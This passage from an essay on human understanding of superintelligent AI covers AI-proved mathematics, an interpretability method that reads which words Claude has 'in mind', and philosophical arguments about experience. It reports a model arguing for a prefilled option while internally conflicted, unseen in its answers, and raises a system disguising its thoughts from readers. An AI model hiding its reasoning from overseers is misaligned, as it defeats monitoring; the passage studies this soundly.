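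So far people seem able to catch up. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points, among a given number in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. By the time of the ten results, OpenAI could list five further papers inspired by the disproof, on subjects as different as arithmetic with real numbers and how much two computers must communicate to solve a problem together. Mathematicians can cite a theorem without knowing why it is true, and some may have used AI for the new work too, but it is hard to apply an argument in other fields without understanding much of it.

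Mathematicians could fall behind even if they were able to understand every proof. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 important proofs a year and the world's experts have time to master 100. After ten years, there would be 9,000 theorems that were certain and useful but whose proofs no expert had mastered. A mathematician could understand any one of them after a few months of study, but together they would form a science that people could use without having really learned it.

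### How much of a model's thinking goes into words

People could also try to read a system's thoughts directly. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a method for doing this with Anthropic's Claude models. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, into a slightly different one. The researchers measured how a small change to the state at a middle layer affects the state at the last layer, from which the model picks its words. Averaging over a thousand texts gives

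*J*(ℓ) = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)],

where *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the state at layer ℓ when the model has reached word *t*, and *t*′ is that word or any later one. From *J*(ℓ) one can work out, for each word in the model's vocabulary, which change to the state would make the model more disposed to say it, now or later. The researchers can then list the words the model is closest to having in mind, even if it never uses them.

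In one test, a user mentions having taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. Before Claude begins its reply, the list contains "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose is safe, the list contains "safe" and "safely".

Typically about 25 of these word-like patterns are active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal state. But when the researchers suppressed them heavily, Claude's accuracy on questions that need two steps of silent reasoning fell almost to zero, though it could still judge whether a sentence was grammatical or a review was favourable.

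Much of the other nine tenths of the model's thinking seems to be grammar and bookkeeping rather than ideas that are beyond words. People also do things they can't describe, such as moving their tongues to speak. But the method could easily miss ideas that are beyond words, because it looks only for patterns that correspond to single words or parts of words. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active without showing how the model connects them. In some places the words it lists make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether they are seeing noise, an idea without a one-word name or something meaningful that they fail to recognise. A concept that no human had ever formed might produce a similar list.

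The same study has an example of something a model could have put into words but didn't. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of goals, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then started its answer for it with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became strongly active inside the model. Claude still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases, and it never argued for the one it had preferred. Someone who read only its answers would have seen no sign of the conflict.

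These results come from systems that learned to think by predicting human text, so it isn't surprising that human words are useful for describing them. The results give some hope that people could follow a superintelligence's reasoning if it were built the same way. They are little evidence about a system that had spent years developing its own methods, or one that knew people were reading its thoughts and had a reason to disguise them.

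### Knowing what it is like to be someone

The researchers also asked several Claude models to describe what it is like for a person to wait by the phone for news she is dreading. Normally the models wrote about how the wait felt. When the researchers suppressed the word-like patterns, the models still described the person in detail, but their writing read more like a log of events. The researchers take no position on whether Claude experiences anything, and Hugging Face's explainer on the method, *J-Space*, likewise says the findings neither show subjective experience nor rule it out. A system may be able to write movingly about dread without knowing what dread is like.

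In a 1974 article, the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. A bat finds its way by shrieking and listening for echoes. A person can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down all day, but she learns only what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel argued that we couldn't learn this even from a complete description of the bat's brain, because science explains things by moving away from any particular viewpoint, and here the viewpoint is what needs explaining. A superintelligence might likewise be unable to learn what it is like to be a person by studying people.

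Frank Jackson made a related argument in 1982. He imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour and about what happens in people's eyes and brains when they see it. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson argued that she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts aren't physical.

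One reply, from David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow, is that Mary gains abilities rather than facts. She can now imagine, remember and recognise red, much as someone who has read every book about cycling gains an ability when she first rides a bicycle. If they are right, a system without experiences could know every fact about people and still lack abilities like these.

Others, including Brian Loar, think that Mary gains a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. Someone can know that there is water in her glass without knowing that there is H₂O in it, although these are the same fact. On this view, a superintelligence would know the fact about a person's pain but could think of it only from the outside. Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. He argued that nobody can imagine knowing everything physical about colour, and that if someone tried to fool her with a blue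 banana, she would spot the trick. If he is right, a system that knew enough about people would be missing nothing. Jackson later gave up his conclusion, though other philosophers still defend it.

Predicting what someone will do is different from sharing their experience. A few people are born unable to feel pain. Suppose one of them becomes an anaesthetist and learns to judge from a patient's pulse, face and words how much morphine he will ask for. She might do this better than any of her colleagues, and never having felt pain would hardly affect her ability to give the right dose. But when a patient asks whether another year of life would be worth the pain, she has to rely on what people in pain have told her.

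A superintelligence without experiences would have to rely on people in this way for every feeling they have. Conitzer considers such a system among his weaker machines, one that understands the physical world far better than people do but has no access to what it is like to be human. Unlike the Council, its makers might be able to help it by continuing to supply what it lacks. People's reports could fill much of the gap for familiar experiences, but they would be least useful for an option nobody had tried, since nobody could say what it was like.

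If the system did have experiences, they might be as foreign to people as a bat's are. Like Mary leaving her room, the system might be able to learn what a human experience is like, by rebuilding part of itself to work as a human brain does and remembering the result. Even then, it might learn only what dread is like for a being that can switch the dread off. The person waiting by the phone can't switch it off, which is part of what makes the wait so bad. People would have even less chance of knowing the system's viewpoint from within, since they can't rebuild themselves and have more in common with bats than with the system.

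### How to tell a gap of degree from a gap of kind

The gap in understanding between two people is usually one of degree, since the one who is behind could catch up with enough time and help. People and ants differ in kind, because no amount of teaching would get an ant to understand what a fungus is. Researchers could start to find out which type of gap exists between people and AI by repeating the AlphaZero study with increasingly capable systems. They would teach players ideas picked at random from each system, instead of only those that seem teachable, and compare these players with others who spent the same time on ordinary puzzles.

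If people could learn nearly every idea but needed longer for each new system, the gap would be one of degree, but it could still put some ideas beyond any one person's reach. Suppose an expert needs 10 hours to learn a typical idea from one system, 100 hours for one from the next, and ten times as long with each system after that. An idea from the fifth system would take 100,000 hours, more than the 80,000 in a working life of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year. Groups could learn more by dividing the work, as the builders of an airliner do, though no single person would then understand the whole.

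The researchers would also have to check that people had understood an explanation and didn't just find it convincing. They could ask people to predict what the system would do in new cases, or have the system write a true explanation and a false one for the same decision and see whether people could tell them apart. This check would be important because false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones in the experiments on AI and political opinions.

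A difference in kind would be harder to establish, because people's failure to learn something doesn't prove that nobody could. The best evidence would come from asking the system to break each idea into steps small enough for an expert to learn one at a time. If it could do this for every idea, however many steps it took, people would differ from the system only in degree. If it couldn't do this for some ideas, and independent systems rewarded for doing so also failed, people would have good reason to think they had reached the limit of human understanding. With only one system to ask, they would be as badly placed as Golem's listeners, unable to tell whether the machine couldn't explain itself or didn't care to.

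Correct predictions, however many, would not settle whether a superintelligence understood a human viewpoint. It could predict, word for word, how people would describe a new sensation before anyone had felt it. Dennett would say that it understood the sensation. Nagel could reply that it had only predicted the description.
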